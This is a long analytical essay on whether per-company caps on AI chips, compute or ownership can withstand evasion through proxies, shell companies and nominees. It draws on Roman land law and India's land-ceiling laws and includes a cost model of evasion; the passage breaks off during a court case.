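# Can caps on compute or AI ownership per entity survive evasion through proxies?

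## What a cap per owner is and what it is meant to do

A cap per entity is a legal limit on how much of a resource one person, household or company may hold or use. Governments have set such limits on farmland and radio frequencies. Some campaigners and scholars now want them for the computing power used for AI, partly to keep power from concentrating in too few hands. If a law barred any company from holding more than 100,000 AI chips, a company that wanted 200,000 might try to evade the cap by founding a second company and buying the rest in that company's name.

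Much depends on what the law counts as an entity, which could be a person, a family, a registered company or a whole group of companies under one parent. A proxy is a person or company, such as a relative or a subsidiary, that holds or uses a resource on behalf of someone else. A nominee is a proxy who owns property on paper while another person controls and benefits from it. A shell company has little or no business of its own, and its founder uses it to hold assets or make purchases. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately controls or profits from an asset, regardless of whose name is on the title. In the example, two owners on paper have 100,000 chips each, and one beneficial owner has all 200,000. The second 100,000 is the surplus, the amount above the cap that an owner must give up. Legislators can write ownership tests that treat the two companies as one, but officials then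 have to identify the beneficial owner of each company.

### Chips, compute and the worry about power

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very many multiplications and additions at the same time, which make up most of the work of training a model (adjusting it on large amounts of data) and running it afterwards. The usual reference point is the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) made by the American company Nvidia. Compute is the computing power developers use for this work, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The number of operations equals the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each and the time they run. An H100 at full speed carries out about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them would carry out about 2.6 × 10²⁶ in thirty days, though real training runs reach only part of that.

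People who worry about concentrated power look at compute because AI developers need it and few companies have much. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle reportedly own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Goodman (2026) in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*. Such a lead tends to grow, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), because access to compute makes for better models, better models bring in customers, and the customers' money pays for more data centres. Supply is even more concentrated upstream. Sitaraman and Narechania, in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, put Nvidia's share of the market for AI GPUs at between 80 and 95 percent, and only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the smallest chips.

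Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments could regulate compute because of this narrow supply and because a large data centre is hard to hide, a seller can refuse a buyer, and inspectors can count chips. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the properties that would let a state ration compute also help a few firms keep it for themselves, since a resource that is easy to meter and withhold is also easy for a company to fence off.

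### Four things a cap could limit

A legislator could cap the chips a company owns, the compute it uses, the shares someone holds in AI companies, or the capability of a model. Owners can technically comply with any of these caps without fulfilling its purpose.

A cap on the chips each entity owns has an obvious gap, because it does not count the chips an entity rents. The website CalcSnippets reports that in May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with roughly 220,000 GPUs. SpaceX still owns the chips, so a limit of 100,000 per owner would have put SpaceX over the cap but counted none of them towards Anthropic's total, even though Anthropic directs their work. Renting is ordinary business in this industry, and nobody designed that deal to get round a cap. The biggest owners are often not the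 developers of the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

A cap on compute used would count rented chips as well as owned ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes a limit on the operations an actor may use in a given period from a limit on the hardware it may have. Researchers under a hardware limit can run their machines for longer, since half the chips running for twice the time perform the same number of operations. A limit on operations prevents this, but it can be evaded in another way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that a developer could split a training run into many smaller tasks, each within the limit on a single cluster of chips, which together exceed the threshold. Two companies could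 likewise each train part of one model while staying within their own compute limits.

Even shares, which look easier to count because companies keep registers of them, can be held through a nominee, and a company can gain influence without owning any. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes the early partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, in which OpenAI received cloud computing at a fraction of its cost. In return, Microsoft secured billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a share of OpenAI's future revenue. A cap on shareholdings would not have covered either promise.

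Capability is the hardest of the four to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers stay within common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that perplexity reflects the first stage of training but not the second, reinforcement learning, in which models learn among other things to write code and solve science problems. A developer could therefore make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers can game the measure. For example, a model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly enough to look weaker than it is.

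Capability tests have a similar weakness. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an AI agent's measured capability changes with the amount of compute testers let it use. A model that scores below a capability cap when tested with little compute may exceed the cap once a customer pays for more.

### Spreading power, preventing danger, denying a rival

Most proposed caps that specify a number are meant to improve safety. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, proposes making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. It argues that too low a limit would hamper a few interesting projects, while too high a limit could kill everyone. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, according to the page.

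Anthony Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI*, in *Keep the Future Human*, uses a different unit. It proposes a hard limit of 10²⁷ operations on the total compute that goes into any model's output, and a limit of 10²⁰ operations a second on the speed at which a model runs. Eight H100s at full speed would need about 4,000 years to reach the limit on total compute, so the two proposals would affect very different numbers of people, though their aims are much the same. Aguirre's limit also applies to the model and not its owner, so a developer gains nothing by founding a second company, provided that someone adds up all the compute that went into the model. He concedes that such caps will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and perhaps less relevant as algorithms improve. This is already happening. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026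 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is a tenth of the proposed limit.

Other safety proposals restrict how a company divides its compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that American companies devote at least, say, 70 percent of their compute to serving outside customers, and state that their concern is existential risk. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share that goes to research on stronger capabilities at 15 percent, with independent auditors checking compliance. A company gains nothing by splitting in two unless one half escapes the audit, because 15 percent of each half adds up to 15 percent of the whole. But this kind of rule does nothing to spread power, since the largest company remains the largest.

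Scholars who do want to spread power have mostly proposed tools other than numerical caps. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that an AI oligopoly would harm democracy and widen economic inequality as well as distort markets. They would either bar cloud companies from also selling AI models or require them to serve all customers on equal terms. They also want the state to offer its own cloud computing. In their shorter policy brief, Sitaraman and Narechania defend the ban on mixed businesses as simple to administer, because a company breaks the rule just by entering the forbidden line of business, so nobody needs to monitor its conduct. This holds only if officials know who owns each business. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* goes further and raises the possibility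 of preventing Big Tech companies from owning data centres, which would in effect be a cap of zero for one class of owner.

The closest proposal to a compute cap with this purpose is reported second-hand in *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of the damage that language models can do. It mentions antitrust scholars who argue for "compute quotas" modeled on spectrum caps, which limit how much of the airwaves one telephone company may hold. No country appears to have passed such a quota as of early December 2026. American bills have taken other approaches. The CREATE AI Act, which CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, supports, would widen researchers' access to computing. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public equity stakes in AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that this would invite political meddling and cronyism.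 Neither bill would limit how much compute a company may hold.

The remaining aim is to deny compute to a rival state. The American limits on AI chips per buyer, one of which is 75,000 chips, serve this aim.

Authors often pursue more than one of these aims. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would delay superintelligence until 2040 and also let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The aims can also conflict. In 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

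How much evasion a cap can survive depends on its aim. If the aim is to keep chips from a rival state, any shipment that gets there through a shell company in a third country is a failure, even if all other buyers comply, but an American firm that holds chips through two domestic subsidiaries does no harm. A cap meant for safety can also tolerate little evasion, because one hidden cluster may be enough for a dangerous training run. A cap meant to spread power can partly succeed even if some owners evade it. If ten owners must each give up half their chips and two hide theirs, the other eight have still given up half. But this kind of cap fails if the owners all secretly take orders from one person. A safety inspector with access to every site might accept a hundred such owners, but power would be as concentrated as before.

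### Why land is the comparison

There is no such law on compute to study, so the best evidence comes from land. For most of recorded history, land was the main source of wealth, and those who owned it usually held political power. A land ceiling limits how much farmland a person or family may own, and the state takes and redistributes the excess. Governments as different as those of Egypt, India, Japan and the Philippines imposed ceilings in the twentieth century, and owners had decades to respond. Few writers have compared land with compute directly, so the comparison has to rest on separate evidence about each.

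The problem of proxies is older than these reforms. In 367 BC, by the traditional date, the Roman tribunes Gaius Licinius Stolo and Lucius Sextius passed a law barring anyone from holding more than 500 jugera, about 330 acres. Appian, in *Civil Wars*, describes it as a limit on public land, which Rome had won in war, and says holders had to swear to obey it. According to him, most of them ignored it, and the few who pretended to comply "conveyed their lands to their relations fraudulently". Plutarch, in *Tiberius and Caius Gracchus* (translated 1921), says the rich first took over poor men's tenancies through "fictitious personages", an early form of nominee, and later held most of the land openly in their own names. When Tiberius Gracchus revived the limit in 133 BC, he allowed each son of an existing occupier to hold half that amount, so families could do openly some of what they had done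 by fraud.

The best-known offender was Stolo himself. Livy, in *Ab urbe condita* (translated 1912), reports that Stolo and his son together occupied 1,000 jugera, twice the limit, and that Stolo had emancipated his son to evade the law. A Roman son ordinarily remained in his father's legal power until the father died, and could own nothing in his own right. Emancipation ended that power and gave the household a second legal holder. Stolo was still fined 10,000 ases, the bronze coin of the time. Plutarch, in *Life of Camillus*, also says Stolo was punished under his own law but doesn't mention the son. Both men wrote centuries after the event, and Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* quotes the historian Stephen Oakley as saying that a large part of Livy's narrative about these laws "seems implausible and self-contradictory". The story is safer evidence of how Romans in Livy's day expected an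 owner to evade a cap than of what Stolo did.

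## Three answers to the question

Owners have been getting round caps since Roman times, and people who study such laws draw three conclusions. Sceptics conclude that caps do not work, while defenders blame the failures on bad design. A third group thinks that even a cap everyone obeyed would do too little, and prefers taxes, rules on access or public ownership. Several of these writers discuss land and never mention compute, so their arguments apply to compute caps only to the extent that compute resembles land.

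### The sceptics

1. A new legal person, such as a company or a trust, costs very little compared with the assets it can hold.
2. Large owners learn of a cap before it takes effect and have time to transfer their excess.
3. Officials can see whose name is on a title, but not who gives that person orders.
4. Therefore an owner can divide its holdings on paper and go on directing all of them, and the cap changes names and not power.

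The strongest support for this comes from ceilings on land ownership. The World Bank's *Land Policies for Growth and Poverty Reduction* (2003) reports that ceilings had "only a marginal impact on land redistribution", even where conditions for carrying them out were favourable. It attributes the failure mainly to politics. Governments could not or would not act quickly, which gave landlords time to subdivide their estates on paper, and they exempted valuable crops such as sugar and bananas, which left room for corruption. Some investors also avoided the ceilings lawfully, by assembling plantations through long leases from many smallholders.

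The World Bank is less sceptical about very high ceilings. It accepts that a limit above, say, 1,000 hectares may be justified to deter speculators after a land reform, if the state can enforce it. Its doubts are about using low ceilings to break up existing estates.

Some evidence supports the third premise for AI. According to the AI Now Institute, large technology companies already finance and build data centres through special-purpose vehicles, separate legal entities that keep a deal and its debts off the parent company's balance sheet. The companies have no cap to evade at present, but the same entities could hold chips. The institute proposes making companies disclose the whole deal, so it evidently thinks officials could identify who is behind these entities if the law required disclosure. Use is harder to trace than ownership. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns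 that auditors may struggle to detect a training run split between separate clusters unless they can link the records from all the clusters.

Market-minded critics distrust the officials more than the owners. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues against government ownership of AI companies. It does not discuss caps, but its reasoning would apply to an office that enforced them. It quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to equate the public's interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later asked Kahn to deal with this problem at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that the only effective solution was to abolish it. If he was right about regulators in general, a compute office that dealt every day with the same four or five companies would probably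 start granting them exceptions.

### When it pays to use proxies

The sceptics' first premise is a claim about costs, so it can be put as arithmetic. Let H be the number of chips an owner has and C the cap. The owner can hold C chips in its own name and needs proxies for the rest. The number of proxies, n, is

n = ⌈H/C⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Evasion pays when

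V > nf + qW + pF

The symbols stand for the following:

- V is what the owner gains by keeping the excess instead of giving it up, so any payment the owner would have received for it counts against V.
- W is the full value of the excess to the owner.
- f is the cost of founding and running one proxy.
- q is the share of the excess that the owner expects to lose because proxies keep it for themselves.
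- p is the chance that officials uncover the scheme.
- F is what the owner then loses, which is any fine plus the hidden chips that the proxies have not already kept.

The first two terms on the right are the cost of the proxies, and the last is the expected penalty. The World Bank similarly observes that restrictions on land sales raise the cost of some actions but will not stop them if the rewards for evading the restrictions are high enough.

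The term qW is easy to overlook. An owner who has put property in someone else's name to hide it from the state can hardly go to court to get it back. Such insecurity can be expensive. Landowners in Nicaragua got round a temporary ban on sales by granting long leases with a promise to sell later, and the World Bank reports that land changed hands at much lower prices because neither side could be sure of the deal.

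Suppose a company has 300,000 chips and the cap is 75,000, the same figure as one of the American limits per buyer. The company needs three proxies to hold the other 225,000 chips, which are worth $6.75 billion at $30,000 each, the minimum price implied by the figure from If Anyone Builds It. Suppose also that each proxy costs $10 million and that the company expects to lose 2 percent of these chips to disloyal proxies. These two figures are invented, but they are not obviously too low for subsidiaries that the company controls. The proxies then cost $30 million in fees and $135 million in expected losses, or about 2.4 percent of the value of the chips they hold.

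The table gives the chance of discovery above which evasion stops paying, under different rules.

| Rule | Evasion stops paying when the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|
| State takes the excess without payment; no fine | over 99% |
| Same, with the cap lowered to 25,000 (11 proxies) | 99% |
| Same as the first row, but proxies keep 30% | over 99% |
| Same as the first row, plus a fine of twice the value of the excess | 33% |
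| State pays $20,000 a chip; no fine | 32% |
| State pays $20,000 a chip, and proxies keep 30% | 4% |
| Payment, disloyal proxies and fine together | 1% |

The first row shows the sceptics' strongest case. If the state takes the excess whether or not owners hide it, and imposes no further penalty on those it catches, owners have almost nothing to lose by hiding it. Lowering the cap barely helps, because extra proxies are cheap. The risk of disloyal proxies doesn't deter owners under this rule either, since they would rather lose 30 percent of the excess than all of it.

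Payment changes this, because an owner who complies now has something to keep. An order to sell the excess to other companies would have a similar effect without costing the state $4.5 billion. A law can also make proxies less reliable by refusing to enforce private agreements between owners and nominees, or by rewarding nominees who report them. But a subsidiary is unlikely to betray the parent that controls it, so the law would first need an aggregation rule, which counts the holdings of related companies as one and forces an owner to rely on outsiders. To catch owners who transfer their excess as soon as they hear of the law, legislators can count what each owner held on a past date.

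The fine in the example is $13.5 billion, more than the $9 billion that all 300,000 chips are worth, so it would deter only a company with plenty of other assets. A cap meant to spread power also has to deter owners who want power, and they may be the hardest to deter, since a chip could be worth far more to them than its $30,000 price. If each chip is worth $60,000 to the owner and the state pays $20,000, the chance of discovery has to exceed 66 percent rather than 32 percent.

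### The defenders

1. Several governments used ceilings to move a large share of farmland to smallholders within a few years.
2. Landowners in those countries had relatives and nominees, as landowners had elsewhere.
3. What differed was that the law took effect quickly, left few gaps, and was not in the hands of the landowners' friends.
4. Therefore proxies defeat a cap only when the law is slow, loosely drafted or run by the owners' friends.

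Defenders chiefly have Japan, Taiwan and South Korea in mind. Lipton and Saghai (2017), in *Food security, farmland access ethics, and land reform*, defend "classic" land reform, which relies on ceilings. They estimate that reforms in favour of smallholders have affected more than 1 billion people since 1950, and judge that the reforms have "largely succeeded" when governments also invested in small farms. The estimate includes people whom the reforms reached only through the land market, so it does not measure how much the ceilings achieved by themselves.

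Their reasons for wanting a ceiling are close to the worry about AI. One aim is to reduce the power of elites. They argue that a family with its own land depends less on one or two "rural tyrants" for work, loans and trade, and is therefore freer even if large inequalities remain.

Defenders also dispute that evasion always defeats a cap's purpose. In a 2009 book on land reform, Lipton argues that avoidance and evasion sometimes advance a law's main aims. If a landlord sells fifty hectares to his tenants to get below the ceiling before officials arrive, the tenants have the land even though the state has taken nothing. A transfer to a nephew who runs the farm himself also disperses some control. The sceptics' arithmetic applies only to transfers that leave the original owner in charge.

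The defenders' best support in the AI literature is the technical point that large stocks of chips are hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, says that cloud companies know how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and that governments could require these companies to check the identity of large customers without burdening small ones. *Keep the Future Human* calls compute "much, much easier to control" than software. Neither proposes limiting ownership as a way to spread power. Both support the claim that officials could count chips, but they leave open whether officials could tell whose chips they were.

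The defenders conclude too much from a few successful reforms. Those reforms refute the claim that proxies always defeat a cap, but they don't prove that a fast, tightly drafted law would succeed wherever it was tried. The circumstances that let a government pass such a law may also have weakened the landowners.

### The case for other instruments

1. Suppose that every owner obeyed the cap.
2. Where a resource is more productive in large units, dividing it reduces what it produces.
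3. People who own none of it would still have to rent from someone who does, on the owner's terms.
4. Taxes, rules on access and public ownership can change who profits and on what terms people get access, without dividing the resource.
5. Therefore these instruments do more than even a perfect cap.

*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes the legal tradition behind much of this. American lawmakers have long placed special duties on businesses that others depend on, such as railways, banks, wharves and grain elevators. Many of these are natural monopolies, in which one or a few firms can serve the whole market most efficiently. Splitting such a firm raises costs, and customers may still be stuck with one supplier if switching is expensive.

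The second premise has more support in the case of AI than in the case of land. Lipton and Saghai argue that small farms produce more per hectare in poor countries, where labour is plentiful and capital scarce, while large farms produce more in rich countries, where capital is plentiful and labour scarce. Land ceilings in Asia could therefore raise output while spreading ownership. An AI data centre needs much capital and few workers, so by the same reasoning a cap on chips would be more likely to reduce output.

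In support of the third premise, Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a cloud company that had sold all its other businesses could still choose its customers or charge some of them prohibitive prices. They would therefore add requirements for equal access and published prices to any break-up. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes barring developers of the main AI models from using price, speed or quality of service to hold back companies that compete with their own applications. Giving away models does not remove the dependence on compute. Goodman cites a 2024 US Commerce Department report that found that access to compute limits what people can do even with models that anyone may download.

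Rules on access are not easy to enforce either. They are more complicated than a ban on mixed businesses, and Narechania and Sitaraman concede that customers may be afraid to report a company they depend on. Although officials have less need to identify the beneficial owner, they have to watch each company's behavior more closely.

Public ownership can mean adding capacity or taking over what exists. The European Union has added capacity. It pools publicly owned supercomputers under a body called EuroHPC and, since a 2024 rule change, has offered some of that capacity for training AI, as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* describes. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take over existing capacity through a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*,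 from his Senate office. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

The tax would apply only to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, so companies could again use proxies to avoid it. Unless the law counts related companies as one, a company with $600 million in sales could split into four and owe nothing. A flat tax on every chip would avoid this problem, because a 1 percent tax on 300,000 chips comes to the same total however many owners share them.

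Supporters of other instruments disagree about the role of the state. The World Bank thinks a land tax could bring land onto the market at less cost than a ceiling. The R Street Institute would accept broad taxes or general rules, but rejects public stakes. It cites as a warning the Trump administration's use of its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The Cato Institute (2026) fears that public stakes would make AI policy "a vehicle for state control". American Action Forum reads the Sanders bill as requiring the public's representatives on company boards to pursue the commission's goals even against the company's financial interests, and as preventing shareholders from suing them for it. Supporters of the bill would presumably reply that this is the purpose of public control.

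Land reform gives the critics some evidence. In Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and elsewhere, governments seized large estates and forced the land into state or collective farms. Lipton and Saghai, who favour redistribution, call this a "terrible detour", in which wealth and power often passed to a new elite of farm managers.

### Where they disagree

The three camps disagree about whether officials can tell who is behind a proxy, whether the state that enforces a cap is independent of the owners, whether compute is easier to count than land, and whether dispersing holdings also disperses power.

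Sceptics and defenders disagree about p, the chance that officials discover a proxy. The table suggests that a one-in-three chance can be enough if the law also imposes a heavy fine or pays for the excess. A sceptic has to show that the chance would be lower than that.

The independence of officials matters to all three answers, because owners who influence the tax office or the utility regulator can weaken those instruments too. Heim and colleagues, who think compute governance is feasible, also warn that companies may try to capture the regulator and that officials may abuse their control over compute. *Draconian measures can increase the risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that whoever ran a strict regime of control over the world's compute would necessarily hold great power, and might use it to make authoritarian rule permanent. A cap per company would need much less enforcement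 than that global regime, but the more thoroughly officials look for proxies, the closer they come to it.

Chips come from few suppliers and usually sit in large buildings, which makes a cap easier to enforce, but unlike fields, they can be moved and rented to remote users. Counting chips may also become less useful. Heim and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A cap on large holdings would not restrict a system of that size.

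The third camp differs from the other two on the last question, since sceptics and defenders mostly assume that a cap would spread power if owners obeyed it. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates three dimensions of concentration that people often conflate, and the number of leading developers is only one of them. Dispersal may also not last. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those that struck the railways could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals. A cap on holdings would forbid many such purchases, which is close to the only use of land ceilings that the World Bank is willing to defend.

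## How owners got round India's land ceilings

Under India's constitution the states control farmland and the central government can only advise them, so India has had many ceiling laws. Statutes, court judgments and ministers' answers to parliament show how owners kept land above the limit. Some of their methods were fraudulent, and others were lawful because legislators had written them into the ceiling laws.

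### Two waves of law

The states passed their laws in two waves, in 1955–71 and 1972 (Ashokvardhan, 2005). Ashokvardhan, a senior civil servant who wrote *Ceiling Laws in India* for trainee officials, lists four serious loopholes in the first wave. The limits were high. There were so many exempt categories that an owner could often escape by getting his land into one. The limit applied to each individual, so a husband and wife could each hold the maximum. And the laws did not cancel earlier transfers, even though big landowners who saw the laws coming had divided their estates and put land in other people's names "on a very large scale".

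Not every state made all four mistakes. The 1960 ceiling act in Uttar Pradesh, a large northern state, set a basic limit of 40 acres of good land and disregarded most transfers after 20 August 1959. The state published its reasons for the bill nine days later, so an owner who waited for that announcement was too late. Nationally, though, the first wave achieved little. In 1973 the Planning Commission's *Report of the Task Force on Agrarian Relations* put the surplus declared so far at about one million hectares (2.5 million acres). The task force blamed high ceilings, exemptions, transfers and partitions in bad faith, and poor enforcement.

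On 23 July 1972 the states' chief ministers agreed on guidelines for stricter laws. The new limits depended on the quality of the land:

- 10 to 18 acres where assured irrigation allowed two crops a year;
- at most 27 acres where it allowed one crop;
- at most 54 acres for other land, with some leeway for deserts and hills.

The limit now applied to a family of five, meaning a husband, a wife and their minor children. Larger families could keep more, up to twice the limit. The guidelines also called for a reference date no later than 24 January 1971. An owner who had transferred land after that date had to prove that the transfer was genuine.

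The states were supposed to pass their new laws by the end of 1972. Delhi, then a territory under the central government, was three years late. The Lok Sabha, the lower house of the national parliament, debated the *Delhi Land Holdings (Ceiling) Amendment Bill* in January 1976.

### From the owner's return to the new owner's field

The procedure in Uttar Pradesh, as later amendments left it, has seven steps.

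1. The state publishes a general notice in its official gazette. Every owner above the ceiling must then file a return within 30 days (50 days in the second wave). It lists all his land, the plots he claims are exempt and the plots he would like to keep.
2. If he files nothing, or leaves something out, a local official draws up the statement instead and gives him at least ten days to object.
3. The official hears any objection and decides how much land is surplus.
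4. The owner has 30 days to appeal to the Commissioner, a more senior official.
5. The Collector, who heads the district administration, takes possession, by force if necessary.
6. The state pays the owner a sum that the act lays down. Anything above 1,000 rupees comes in yearly instalments.
7. The Collector allots the land. Villages short of common land come first, and individuals follow in a legal order of preference.

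Enforcing the ceilings depended on owners reporting their own land. When Punjab asked landowners and tenants for declarations in 1956, few replied, according to Ashokvardhan, and the state had to add a penalty for people who stayed silent or lied.

Owners also had little reason to cooperate, because the 1972 guidelines set the payment for surplus land "well below the market value" so that landless buyers could afford it. This was close to the rule in the first row of the previous section's table, under which hiding the excess is almost always profitable.

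### What the law allowed

The most generous allowance was for sons. The guidelines treated every adult son as a separate unit, so Indian owners did not have to emancipate a son first, as Stolo is said to have done. The guidelines did not cover cases where the father owned all the land. Delhi let him keep another full ceiling's worth of land for each adult son. Uttar Pradesh allowed him only two extra hectares (about five acres) for each son with little or no land, up to a total of six.

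Suppose a couple has one young child and two adult sons. The father owns 100 acres of irrigated land that yields two crops a year, and the ceiling is 18 acres.

| Rule | Acres the family keeps | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| All five people share one ceiling | 18 | 82 |
| Uttar Pradesh rule for sons | 28 | 72 |
| Delhi rule for sons | 54 | 46 |
| Delhi rule, with the land on record as single-crop (limit 27) | 81 | 19 |
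| Delhi rule, with the land on record as dry (limit 54) | 100 | 0 |
| Delhi rule, and three nominees with up to 18 acres each | 100 | 0 |

An owner with 100 acres and a limit of 18 needs five proxies by the formula in the previous section. Delhi's rule provided two, so the owner had to find only three. Delhi and Uttar Pradesh also differed less than it seems. In Uttar Pradesh, a son who already owned land on the reference date counted as a separate holder with a full ceiling, so a family that had divided its land early enough could keep 54 acres there too.

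Families who held land jointly had a similar advantage. Under Hindu law at the time, sons could have a share in ancestral land from birth. D. S. Mathur, who headed the academy that published Ashokvardhan's book, writes in its foreword that some laws treated each shareholder in a joint family as a separate unit. He lists this and the rule for sons among the main reasons ceilings yielded so little. Under such a law, four brothers who farmed 72 acres together would count as holding 18 acres each and have no surplus. This is hard to call evasion, because each brother really does own a quarter, even if the eldest runs the whole farm.

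Other land was exempt from the ceilings. The guidelines kept the existing exemptions for tea, coffee, rubber, cardamom and cocoa plantations, and let states exempt existing religious, charitable and educational trusts of a public nature. Uttar Pradesh tried to stop owners from founding trusts to escape the ceiling by exempting a religious or charitable trust only if it had held the land since before May 1959, spent all its income on religion or charity, and did not benefit the founder's family.

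The act did not exempt private trusts. If the beneficiaries had fixed shares of the income, each beneficiary's share of the land counted towards his own limit, but a trust without fixed shares counted as a separate holder with its own ceiling. A family with an old trust without fixed shares could therefore keep another 18 acres.

The classification of land mattered as much as the number of holders. In most of Uttar Pradesh, 1.5 acres of unirrigated land or 2.5 acres of grove counted as one acre of irrigated land, so an owner could keep 18 acres of irrigated land or 45 acres of grove. The trees had to predate the reference date, and guava, papaya, bananas and vines did not count, presumably because an owner could plant them quickly.

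Officials decided whether a field was irrigated mainly from village registers for the three farming years from 1970 to 1973. An owner could commit fraud by getting a false entry into those registers, but he could also gain without lying, because under the guidelines a private well that came into use after 15 August 1972 did not change the land's classification. Someone with 54 acres of dry land could sink a well in 1973, grow two crops and keep all 54 acres. Ashokvardhan adds that the state itself irrigated large areas over the following thirty years, and that officials urgently needed to reclassify them.

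In the Delhi debate, Jharkhande Rai, who had spent sixteen years in the Uttar Pradesh assembly, predicted that owners would escape the ceiling through the category with the highest limit, 54 acres for orchards and other land. He doubted that the ceiling would yield even the 600 hectares the government expected.

Finally, owners could influence which land they gave up. In Uttar Pradesh, officials had to accept the owner's choice of plots "as far as possible", though they also had to consider whether the land he kept was compact. An owner with good and bad fields would choose to keep the good ones. Mathur describes the quality of the land that states declared surplus and distributed as "abysmally low".

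### What the law forbade

A benami transfer puts land in the name of a nominee. A farzi transfer is a sham in which the sale, or even the buyer, may exist only on paper. India had no general ban on benami property until 1988, but the Uttar Pradesh act already counted whatever a person held "ostensibly in the name of any other person" towards his limit. Owners therefore could not lawfully avoid the ceiling through a benami transfer, whenever they made it.

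In the same Delhi debate, Krishna Chandra Halder, a Communist member, said that landlords had used the names of their servants and of "their living and dead relatives". He added that Delhi's rich landowners had known the bill was coming and had already transferred most of their excess land. Ten years later, a member of the upper house asked whether landlords were using the names of people who did not exist. The minister replied that the government was tightening its laws.

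A genuine sale before the reference date was lawful, and Lipton argues that it also served part of the ceiling's purpose. In Uttar Pradesh, a later sale counted only if someone could prove that it was in good faith, at an adequate price, irrevocable and not for the benefit of the seller's family. The act also reversed the burden of proof for some nominees. If a new name appeared in the register after the reference date and the old holder went on farming the land, officials presumed that he still owned it. This presumption did not cover names already in the register by then, so owners who had transferred their land earliest faced the least risk.

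Another rule made sham sales less attractive. Officials were to take the surplus first from the land the owner still held, and to take land he had transferred only if that was not enough. A man who had put his poor fields in a cousin's name could lose his good ones. If officials took land from a buyer, he could claim his money back from the seller.

Owners changed their methods, and the state kept amending the act in response. Some owners went to court after the reference date and asked for a declaration that their family had divided its land before that date. A 1975 amendment required officials to ignore such declarations.

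Another amendment that year dealt with partnerships. The act divided a firm's land among the partners according to their shares, so an owner with 100 acres could take in nine landless partners and be counted as holding only 10 acres. After 1975, a partner who had owned no land before he joined counted as holding none of the firm's land, and officials assigned his share to the other partners. They could then apply the ceiling to the original owner without proving that his partners were nominees.

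The act treated public companies differently, giving each a single ceiling of 7.30 hectares, the same as for a small family, instead of dividing its land among the shareholders. A company could not raise its limit by adding shareholders, but a person with shares in two public companies did not have to count either company's land as his own.

Landlords in Punjab used real sales to remove tenants whom the law protected from eviction. They sold the land to the tenant, and an accomplice with a legal right of first purchase then bought it, so the tenant lost both the land and his tenancy. Punjab changed its law in 1959 to let such tenants recover what they had lost.

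### Escorts Farms

One dispute in Uttar Pradesh involved a chain of companies, a school, several partnerships and dozens of buyers. It began in 1961 and ended 42 years later with the Supreme Court of India's judgment in *Escorts Farms Ltd. vs The Commissioner, Kumaon Division* (2004).

In 1950 the state released 2,688 acres at the foot of the Himalayas to the former ruler of Kashipur. He was to hold 597 acres himself, and a company in which he owned shares was to lease the rest. Neither could transfer the land without the state's written permission. The company failed to bring its land under cultivation in time, so it joined with a farm machinery firm to found a third company, later called Escorts Farms. By 1954 the land register showed Escorts Farms as tenant of 1,386 acres.

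Officials and judges then disagreed about how much of this was surplus.

| Date | Decision | Surplus in acres |
|---|---|---|
| December 1961 | Local official, under the 40-acre ceiling | 1,163 |
| August 1967 | New decision after a judge sent the case back | 99 |
| March 1968 | Appeal | 153 |
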